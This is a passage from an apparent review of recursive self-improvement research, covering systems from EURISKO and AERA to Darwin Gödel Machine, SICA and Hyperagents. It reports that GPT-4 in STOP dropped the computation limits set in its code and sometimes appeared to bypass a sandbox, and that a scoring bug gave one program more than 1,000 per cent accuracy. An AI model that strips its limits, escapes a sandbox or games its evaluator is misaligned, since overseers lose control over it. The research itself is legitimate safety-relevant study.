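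Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt both programs, found a different obstacle. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that discovery stops unless a program can use its new concepts to form more. If a program starts with n concepts and combines at most k at a time, one round offers on the order of nᵏ candidates, which is a large but limited number. If the program can reuse the results, the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

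His example is the step that took AM from lists to numbers. A heuristic called CANONIZE replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of five things became the same list of five Ts. Lenat named these lists "numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication. But CANONIZE could recognise only a few ways in which lists can differ, and it could do nothing further with a row of identical Ts. AM used it only once. The step also depended partly on Lenat, who saw that the lists stood for numbers.

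By 1987 Lenat thought AM and EURISKO had stalled because they knew too little. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, compares them to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. A graph in the paper shows the rate of discovery continuing to rise with the amount a program knows, and places every program written by then, including EURISKO, on the flat stretch at the far left. Lenat still believed in compounding gains, but thought people would have to supply the first million or so pieces of knowledge by hand, which would take about two centuries of human labour and $50 million. This became the Cyc project. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) had already argued that machine learning and automatic programming failed to scale up because they lacked such a base. Lenat worked on Cyc for most of the rest of his life, but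 it never reached the steep part of the curve.

### Hyperon: programs inside the graph they edit

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Ben Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) presents an architecture of the same name that builds a programming language around Lenat's idea of storing rules alongside other knowledge. Its central store, the Atomspace, is a metagraph, a network in which links can connect other links as well as individual items. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (Goertzel, 2021) explains how to treat programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, as rules for rewriting this metagraph. The rules can themselves be parts of the metagraph, so a program can find and change another program just as it would a fact.

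A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a robot's planner looks three steps ahead, and the Atomspace holds that setting as the entry

`(= (search-depth) 3)`

A second program reviews failed plans and finds that most of them ran into trouble at the fourth step. It searches the Atomspace for the pattern `(= (search-depth) $n)`, where `$n` stands for anything, and the match gives `$n` the value 3. It then looks up its own rule for choosing a new depth:

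`(= (deeper $n) (+ $n 1))`

The rule gives 4, so the program replaces the old entry with `(= (search-depth) 4)`. The next time the planner looks up its search depth, it finds 4 and searches four steps ahead.

So far only the planner has changed. But the rule `deeper` is also an entry in the Atomspace, and the reviewing program could find it in the same way and replace `(+ $n 1)` with `(* $n 2)`. That edit would change the rule that improves the agent, so each later revision would double the search depth instead of adding one.

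These steps don't test whether a depth of four is better than three, or whether doubling is wise. Doubling could soon use up the robot's computing power, because the number of possible plans usually grows very fast with depth. MeTTa makes the edit possible, but the designers still have to decide what triggers it, which test it must pass and which entries no program may change. If they leave the test in a part of the Atomspace that programs can edit, they recreate the conditions that produced H59.

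Hyperon's designers expect it to reach human-level intelligence through a mixture of autonomous learning and human education and supervision. They also expected architectures centred on language models not to reach it, a prediction that looks weaker in late 2026 than in 2023. Newer work on the project goes beyond hand-written rules. *ActPC-Geom* (2025) aims to combine neural and symbolic learning while a system runs, and it cites Goertzel's 2024 proposal to use an "algorithmic chemistry", a population of small programs that transform one another, as a possible core for Hyperon. These are designs for self-change, and the project has yet to demonstrate that Hyperon can repeatedly rewrite its own learning methods and benefit each time.

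### AERA: growing from a seed

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, changes itself as a side effect of normal operation, whereas most rewrites in EURISKO begin with a task on an agenda. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) presents AERA as a design for controllers that have to keep working in places their builders couldn't fully describe, such as a household or a power grid. Its designers included Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, who had worked together on implementing the Gödel machine.

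An AERA system starts with a seed, a small amount of code and knowledge that lets it begin to act and learn. As it gains experience, it builds small models, each predicting that one pattern of events will follow another. A household robot might form the model "if I hold out a cup and say 'here', the person takes it". The robot can use this model to predict what the person will do, or work backwards from the goal of giving the person the cup to the actions that achieve it. The system keeps models that predict well and drops those that perform poorly.

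The system also models itself, including how it is likely to react and whether it is likely to succeed. It needs this self-model partly because time and memory are always too short to follow every line of reasoning. It prioritizes those most relevant to its current goals, and the self-model helps it move computing power to the most urgent ones. Nivel and colleagues expect a best effort under these conditions, not optimal behaviour. That is far less than Schmidhuber's theorem offers, but a system can achieve it without a complete formal model of the world.

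The prototype learned to take part in live, multimodal dialogue with people by observing such dialogue. This is a demanding task for a system that starts from a small seed, and the result is stronger evidence than any available for Hyperon's self-modification. But it is mainly evidence of learning. Recursion would also require the models the system built in its early hours to help it learn new kinds of task faster.

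As the word "bounded" in the paper's title suggests, its approach to safety centers on limiting self-improvement. Nivel and colleagues don't let the system rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could change that part might break the constraints its designers had set. The system's mission and limited resources also bound its self-improvement.

The protection doesn't ensure that the system pursues all its main objectives. When resources are scarce, the system may postpone or drop some in favour of others, so it could neglect a goal for a long time without changing it. Its operators also can't control it directly. They can give it instructions, but the system evaluates these in the light of what it already knows, as a person would. Nivel and colleagues treat this as part of what makes a system autonomous, and they want it to run for long periods without its designers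 stepping in. If the protected motivations contain a mistake, the people who could correct it may have a hard time getting the system to accept the correction.

### NARS: beliefs about its own operations

AERA's working definition of intelligence is adapting with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. It comes from Pei Wang, the computer scientist who designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Unlike a Gödel machine, NARS has no fixed axioms about the world and can revise any of its beliefs in response to further experience.

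Each belief carries two numbers. If w is the amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the part that supports it, then the belief's frequency f and confidence c are

f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + 1),

where the 1 is a constant that designers can vary. Frequency measures how often the statement has held, and confidence measures how well it would stand up to new evidence.

The same arithmetic can apply to the system's beliefs about itself. Suppose a robot running NARS has tried its grip operation 10 times and picked up the cup 8 times. Its belief that gripping works has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. Then the gripper wears out, and only 2 of the next 10 attempts succeed. Pooling all 20 attempts gives a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of about 0.95. If the robot believes that scooping the cup up works 70 per cent of the time, it now has a reason to scoop instead,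 without needing a special routine to detect worn grippers. However, the estimate is still well above the recent success rate of 0.2, because simple pooling weights old and new attempts equally.

Wang divides the logic behind NARS into nine levels, from simple statements about categories up to self-monitoring and introspection. NARS can change its beliefs and the priority of each, but its inference rules and its formulas for updating beliefs stay as the programmers wrote them. For example, it can learn that one of its operations is unreliable, but it can't replace the method it used to learn this. The improvement process, Φ in Dong and colleagues' notation, is therefore constant, which makes NARS safer to modify and less recursive than EURISKO.

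Recent work on NARS has concentrated on the lower levels. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a programming language for NARS agents and leaves out the ninth level. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems from English into NARS's formal language and runs them in a current version of the system. Its benchmark includes only problems for which NARS reaches the expected answer. This is a sensible way to check the translations, but it gives little indication of how often NARS would fail on problems in general, and it doesn't test self-knowledge.

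### Does explicit structure make self-change easier to check?

The case for explicit parts is strongest after something has gone wrong. Lenat could find out what H59 was doing because it was a single named rule with a recorded worth, and he could watch it run. If the same behavior had been spread across millions of weights, he would have had no single rule to inspect. Small parts also make a change easier to undo, since removing one heuristic leaves the others unchanged.

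But being able to read a change does not necessarily let a person predict its effects. Every line of EURISKO's control code was open to inspection, yet changes to it caused bugs each time. Lenat describes large programs as thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, where almost any random alteration produces an error. The effect of a new rule depends on all the rules around it. The number of changes is also a problem. Lenat could review a night's worth of new heuristics each morning, but AERA adds and deletes models continually while it follows a vast number of lines of reasoning in parallel. A person could read any one of these models and still not know whether the system as a whole had improved. To determine that, explicit architectures need the same kind of test as any other system, such as the comparisons on fresh cases that Wu and colleagues require.

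Chen and colleagues cite another argument for explicit structure. Zenil argues that language models that train on their own output can't improve without limit unless they also build symbolic models or receive a steady stream of outside information. If the argument is right, it suggests that architectures like Hyperon contain something that language models need for open-ended improvement. Symbolic structure isn't necessarily enough, since EURISKO was entirely symbolic and still stalled. Chen and colleagues also distinguish recursive improvement from unbounded improvement, and a system can improve itself recursively but reach a limit quite soon.

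EURISKO's record suggests that such a ceiling might come from the evaluator, which limits what a system can learn however freely the system can rewrite itself. EURISKO got its best results in areas where it could run an experiment and get a clear answer, such as simulated battles and the behaviour of circuits. Lenat saw that a discovery program that experiments only in a simulated world built on Newton's laws may rediscover those laws but won't find Einstein's.

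The nearest thing to evidence of compounding comes from a lesser-known EURISKO project that simulated biological evolution. The program learned heuristics about which mutations go well together, such as thicker fur with a thicker layer of fat. The simulated animals hardly progressed with random mutations but progressed quickly with the learned heuristics. This shows that a program can find rules that speed up its own search. But Lenat compared the learned heuristics only with random mutation, not with the heuristics the program started from, so the result doesn't show whether later rounds of learning added more than earlier ones.

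It may now be possible to run the missing comparison between a copy of EURISKO that revises its heuristics and one whose heuristics stay fixed, counting the useful discoveries each makes per hour. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame recounts finding the program's code in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it on a modern computer. The test would have to leave out Lenat's morning reviews or give both copies the same ones. Otherwise it would measure the 60 per cent of the work that he did himself.

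## How do language-model agents rewrite their own code?

Language models are much better than EURISKO was at rewriting control code, because they have learned from large amounts of human-written code. A model can read a program, work out roughly what each part does and edit it, and the edited program often still runs. An agent's scaffold is an ordinary program, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold with the same tools it uses to repair other software.

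A language-model agent can test an edit to its own code on a copy of itself. For example, it can add a search tool to the copy, start it and give it some bugs to repair. If the copy crashes, the original still works. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on trials like this instead of proofs, because a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup may confuse it in another, depending on the task and on how its model was trained. Designs that rely on trials differ mainly in how much of its own code an agent can change.

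### STOP: an improver that takes itself as input

The earliest of these designs can change only one short program. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a simple improver. It takes a piece of code and a utility function that scores such code, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself. It only needs a utility function for improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. If û is that average, L the language model and Iₜ the improver after t rounds, then

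Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The old improver appears twice on the right because it both does the work and is the code that the work changes.

The main practice task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of 10 bits with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s, but some of the labels are wrong. A program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 changed how the improver searched for solutions as well as the wording of its prompt. After 10 rounds, one improver kept the three best solutions so far and alternated between refining them and trying something new. Others resembled Tree of Thoughts, a search method published after GPT-4's training data ended.

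An improver trained on the parity puzzle also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. On 3-SAT, a logic problem, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent, although on a scheduling-like assignment problem it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent. But the method needed a strong model. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the damaged improver then wrote the next one.

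When Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on computation into the improver's code, GPT-4 often left them out of later versions for "simplification". Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected them. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 revisions of the improver, and 0.42 per cent of them appeared to bypass a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what code can do. A written warning made no significant difference. In another case, a program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent.

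Zelikman and colleagues don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. But STOP does change its own improver, as the strict definition requires.

### Gödel Agent: editing a program while it runs

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent change any part of its own program through monkey patching, a technique for replacing parts of a Python program in memory while it runs. A language model chooses among four initial actions: reading the agent's current code, testing its performance, replacing some of the code, or beginning another round. The code that makes and carries out this choice is also in memory, so the agent can rewrite the way it improves itself.

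Yin and colleagues started Gödel Agent with a simple method, asking the model to reason step by step, and let the agent revise itself for up to 30 rounds. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the revised agent scored 64.2 per cent with GPT-3.5, compared with 28.0 per cent for step-by-step reasoning alone and 53.4 per cent for Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed agent designs other agents. On three other benchmarks, Gödel Agent's lead over Meta Agent Search was less than two points.

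Some of the agent's best results came from using stronger models or ordinary code rather than making better use of its original model. With no restrictions, it scored 90.6 per cent on MGSM, and Yin and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the agent calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o. In the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24, six attempts to improve the agent's use of the language model failed. The agent then solved every puzzle by replacing the model with an ordinary search program, which was good engineering but improved the agent only at this game.

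Editing a live program is also risky. In 100 trials on MGSM, performance fell temporarily in 92 and ended below the starting level in 14. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. Without the error-handling tool, the MGSM score fell from 64.2 to 49.4 per cent.

### SICA: the best version edits the codebase

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, edits files on disk and starts each new version separately, so a bad edit doesn't destroy the version that made it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let SICA change its entire codebase, including its prompts, tools and overseer. The overseer is a second model process that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or off task, and can stop it.

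In each round, the best version so far looks through the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. To decide which version is best, Robeyns and colleagues used the formula

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

where the score runs from 0 to 1, and costs above $10 count as $10. An agent that runs out of time loses half its utility. The weights matter, because an agent that fails instantly at no cost gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the problem just within both limits.

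SICA's main test was a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. SICA solved 17 per cent of the tasks at the start and 53 per cent at its best, in the fourteenth of 15 rounds. The API cost was about $7,000. Progress was uneven, with scores of 44, 27 and 53 per cent in three successive rounds. On 50 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so small changes from one round to the next could easily be due to chance.

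Much of SICA's early gain came from becoming faster. At first it had to rewrite a whole file to change any part of it, and it had only five minutes per task. It soon wrote itself tools for editing part of a file. SICA improved little on hard mathematics and science questions, where file editing hardly matters. It often passed the question to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that already did well alone, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of SICA's additions interrupted the model's own reasoning.

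They also found that early ideas shaped later ones. A poor first idea, such as focusing too much on caching open files, tended to lead to more variations of the same idea. Always building on the best version so far makes it hard for the agent to move on to different ideas.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine deals with this problem by keeping an archive of every version that still works. It begins with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model for the main experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with frozen weights. In outline, the procedure is:

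```
archive = [first agent and its score]
repeat 80 times:
    parent   = draw an agent from the archive,
               favouring high scores and few children
    target   = draw a task the parent failed, or a general goal
    proposal = o1 studies the parent's code and logs
               and suggests one general improvement
    child    = the parent carries out the proposal
               on a copy of its own code
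    test the child on benchmark tasks
    if the child runs and can still edit code:
        add the child and its score to the archive
```

To choose a parent, the program gives each agent a weight. If α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n the number of its children that can still edit code, the weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

The first factor favours agents that perform well, and the second favours agents that have had fewer chances to produce a successor. For example, an agent that solved 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, and one that solved 20 per cent and has no children gets 0.05. If these three were the whole archive, the program would choose them 24, 65 and 11 per cent of the time. Agents with perfect scores are ineligible, but every other agent has some chance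 of being chosen.

The program then picks something for the parent to work on. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which re-analyses the machine's logs, reports that the program first considers three general goals in order: avoiding empty answers, coping with randomness in the model's output, and handling conversations that grow too long. It picks each goal it reaches with a probability of 25 per cent, skipping the first or last if the parent hasn't had that problem. If it picks none of them, it draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random, which happens about 42 per cent of the time for a parent that has had both problems.

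When the parent agent fails a task, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It then describes one improvement, written like a request to a software engineer, and its instructions require the improvement to be useful on any project. The agent modifies its own code, but o1 decides what to change. Because o1 had access to the hidden tests, it could have passed on answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, but the tasks still aren't a held-out test.

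The program tests each child in stages to save money. Each child first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves more than 40 per cent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. A working child joins the archive even if it scored worse than its parent. This is a less demanding substitute for a Gödel machine's proof that switching is better than waiting, because the old version stays in the archive and the program can return to it to try another rewrite.

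### Six edits from the first agent to the best

The best agent on SWE-bench descended from the first through six edits, all of which a person can read:

1. The agent checks whether its answer is empty or changes only test files. If so, it starts again, up to a limit of three attempts.
2. It can view a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. It can replace one specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.
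4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages and continues.
5. It writes up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and asks a model to choose the best.
6. It shows its earlier solutions and their test results to the model before each new attempt, and asks the model to choose only if the best solutions tie.

Edits 2 and 3 fix an obvious weakness of the first agent, and SICA made similar changes to itself. Edits 1, 5 and 6 permanently make the agent do more computation on each task, so their gains come from both extra computation and lasting change, which Niu and colleagues treat as distinct. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

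The edits were useful but not especially polished. The first edit's check recognises a test file only if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. It would therefore treat `package/tests/test_table.py` as ordinary source code and accept an answer that changed nothing else. A programmer could spot this flaw in a minute by reviewing the edit, but not by looking at a benchmark score.

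Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A program that always built on the highest scorer would probably have dropped both versions.

### What the benchmark results show

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the machine on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks. They compared the full machine with three reduced versions.

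| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the machine made almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every edit after it. When the first agent made all the edits, scores rose early and then levelled off. The full machine, in which the agent making the edits also changed, did better by 10 or 11 points. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of its child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit.

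These figures probably overstate the best agents' ability. The machine picks a winner from dozens of agents using the same tasks that provide the final score, so some of the winner's lead is luck. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent instead of 38.0, while the first agent's score barely changed, at 14.2. The gain was still large, but it shrank from 24 points to 16.5, which gives an idea of how much was luck. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot run and averaged 40.7 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the loop itself seems reliable on that benchmark. They report no repeats for SWE-bench.

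A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a run without the archive or without a changing improver. Most of the money probably went on testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing all of the roughly 41 working children on them would have cost more than $14,000. The run produced an agent about as good as the best open-source system that the benchmark's organisers had checked, which scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks with the same model, but not as good as closed commercial agents.

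Zhang and colleagues then moved the best agents' scaffolds to other models and to the other benchmark.

| Where the scaffold evolved | Where they tested it | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
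| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench scaffold did almost as well on Polyglot as the scaffold that had evolved there, which suggests that most of its benefit came from generally useful tools and not from tricks specific to one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the Polyglot scaffold, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The Polyglot scaffold more than doubled o3-mini's score but added only about one point with either Claude model, so many of its changes may have compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

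### What the machine could not change

The agents could edit only their own code. The models' weights, the benchmark and the whole archive procedure, including the formula for choosing parents, stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues left changes to these for future work. The agents also couldn't edit the diagnosis step. *Hyperagents* (2026), which makes this step editable, points out that people designed it specifically for coding, so the original machine can't easily improve itself in other fields.

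An agent that rewrites its scaffold but keeps its model's weights fixed may be limited in how far it can improve. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin assume that the weights set a ceiling on the agent's quality that no scaffold can raise. The agent's total future gains then can't exceed the gap between its current quality and that ceiling, so in an endless series of improvements the gains must shrink towards zero. However, a new scaffold might let the same model reach solutions that were previously out of reach, so progress could speed up for a while before it levels off.

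Two results are consistent with this. In the transfer tests, the same evolved scaffold scored 33.0 per cent with o3-mini and 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and SICA didn't improve much on reasoning questions. Neither result shows where the ceiling is. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping one model fixed, adding capabilities to its scaffold one at a time, and measuring how many tasks it can solve within many attempts, but they haven't run the experiment.

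### What followed

By 2026, rewriting the scaffold had become an active area of research. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets an agent rewrite all the source code that runs it, along with notes about earlier changes, while a fixed interface calls the model and records each run. Live-SWE-agent starts with only a command line and writes new tools during a task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Live-SWE-agent improved from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. That gain is far smaller than those of 2025, but the starting score was much higher.

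Several newer systems keep the archive and change how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task, so that the next edit can copy what the successful ones did differently. In its experiments, this method performed better and was more efficient than earlier methods on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

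*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes ELITE, a method that revises an agent's code over repeated rounds without using benchmark scores. In each round, a model reads the agent's code, lists several weaknesses, and writes a fix for each one in a separate copy of the current version. Simple scripts check that each copy runs and still has the parts it needs. The model compares the working copies, decides which fixes would work well together, and rewrites those as a single new version. If this version passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the current one.

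On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 86.7 per cent, a difference of less than one task, but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 88.3 per cent and took 3.2 times as long as ELITE. These results fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' finding that gains are largest where checks are strongest. One possible explanation is that a good enough model has already learned what a well-designed coding agent looks like and can recognise many improvements by reading the code.

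The simple checks were still essential, because performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the filter for broken copies. ELITE also cannot detect a version that runs without errors but solves fewer tasks than its parent. Ren and colleagues could identify such versions only by running the benchmark afterwards.

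## Does a better agent become a better improver?

An agent that scores ten points higher after rewriting its scaffold may be no better at making the next rewrite. In that case, each gain adds to the total without helping the agent make further gains. If the agent also gets better at rewriting, later gains become larger or easier to achieve, and progress could speed up. Zhang and colleagues expected that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine that were better at repairing software would also be better at rewriting themselves, because both are coding tasks. Later experiments measure the two abilities separately.

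### Judging agents by their descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be. After each run, the researchers compared each agent's score, which the program had used to choose parents, with the best score among that agent's descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 and 0.27. Squared, these correlations mean that an agent's own score accounts for only about 7 to 19 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

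Part of this mismatch comes from the shape of the family tree. Every agent descends from the first one, so no agent can have a higher-scoring descendant than the first agent's best, although the first agent's own score is usually among the lowest. Other early agents also have more time than later ones to produce a good descendant. And an agent may have high-scoring descendants just because it passed on useful code, rather than because it was good at editing.

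The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses each parent by the combined results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues take the term from the biologist Julian Huxley. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 3 of 10 each, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its two children solved 6 and 7. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which has the higher score and the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour B, whose clade solved 17 of 30 tasks to A's 12. It draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade, based on the results so far, and picks the highest, so a clade with few results is sometimes chosen.

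It also assigns tests one at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. With the experiments' settings, it spreads 800 tests over about 55 agents, or roughly 15 each, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working agent at least 60. Wang and colleagues started all three methods from the same agent and allowed each 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot | CPU-hours, SWE-bench | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
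|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | Got stuck | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beats the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. Its saving in computing time is much larger, though some of that comes from running tests and edits in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Much of the gain carried over to 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the agent had never seen, where it scored 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for its ancestor.

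This is good evidence for choosing parents by their families. But people wrote the selection rule, and it stays the same throughout the run. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, points out that better search results don't by themselves show that the search mechanism has evolved.

### Making the improver editable

Outside programming, there is less reason to expect a better agent to be a better improver. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems but doesn't thereby learn to edit its own code. The paper therefore splits the two jobs between a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes changes. Both belong to one program, called a hyperagent, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself.

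The first meta agent is simple. It gives a frozen model the locations of the code and earlier results, along with the number of rounds left, and asks it to modify anything. In the main experiments, the archive, the formula for choosing parents and the tests stay fixed.

Zhang's team tried the system on two jobs besides coding. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted an AI paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agent practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test required a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. These are median scores from five runs on held-out tests:

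| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Letting the meta agent change made a large difference. Hyperagents did better than a Darwin Gödel Machine whose improver people had customised for each task, but the lead was not statistically significant, so the two performed about equally well. On Polyglot, where the original Darwin Gödel Machine's improver already suited the task, hyperagents did about as well as that machine.

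The team then measured the improver directly. They froze a meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to improve a task agent on an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and recorded the gain of the best result. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero. A meta agent with experience of paper review and robot rewards achieved 0.620, even when it started from the original task agent. The original meta agent achieved 0.100 when it started from the experienced task agent.

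Since each meta agent was frozen during the test, this is strong evidence that one had become a better improver than the other. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the original task agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. Some of the 0.620 therefore comes from correcting a formatting problem that a programmer could probably fix in minutes.

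A longer test gives less reason to expect compounding. The team let hyperagents rewrite themselves for 200 rounds on the grading job. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience helped early on, but the hyperagents without it nearly caught up once they could edit their own meta agents. The frozen, experienced meta agent had also reached 0.630 within 50 rounds, so four times as many rounds and the ability to rewrite the meta agent added only 0.010. There may have been little room for further progress on this job, since a specialist grader built by people scored 0.670 on the same test.

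The experienced meta agents had written code to track scores across generations, and they kept a memory of what had worked. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later version should combine the two. According to another, the next attempt had overcorrected and was accepting 94 per cent of papers. Keeping such notes helps with almost any job, which may be why the skill carried over. *Hyperagents* presents the results as real improvements in the improver, but not yet as evidence of self-accelerating progress.

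Other designs also score the improver by what it produces. In *Skill∞* (2026), the improver is a written set of instructions for improving other instructions, and its score is the average gain it produces. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) revises the improvement method on a slower schedule than the skills it improves. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), ordinary self-improvement plateaued after one or two accepted changes. The next experiment added an outer loop that rewrites the improvement method while the evaluator and final test stay fixed.

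### AIDE²: improving an agent that does research

Any of these gains could partly come from using more computation. *Dalek* (2026) cites experiments in which automatic scaffold rewriting, given the same feedback and amount of computation, didn't consistently beat letting the original agent do more work on each task. Chen and colleagues attribute a large share of current gains to better engineering rather than recursive improvement.

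In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by giving every version of their agent the same budget. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that improves code through experiments, a task much closer to self-improvement than bug repair is.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent receives working code and a score to raise. The task might be to make a trained model more accurate, find a better algorithm for a programming contest, or improve another agent's scaffold. The agent edits the code, runs it, sees a public score, and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on model calls and computing. Then it submits one solution.

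In the outer loop, another agent does the same thing to the research agent's own code. It reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite, and the system tests the new version on every task. If rₜ is the score of the solution submitted for task t, measured on data that the research agent never sees, then the grade of agent a over T tasks is

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T.

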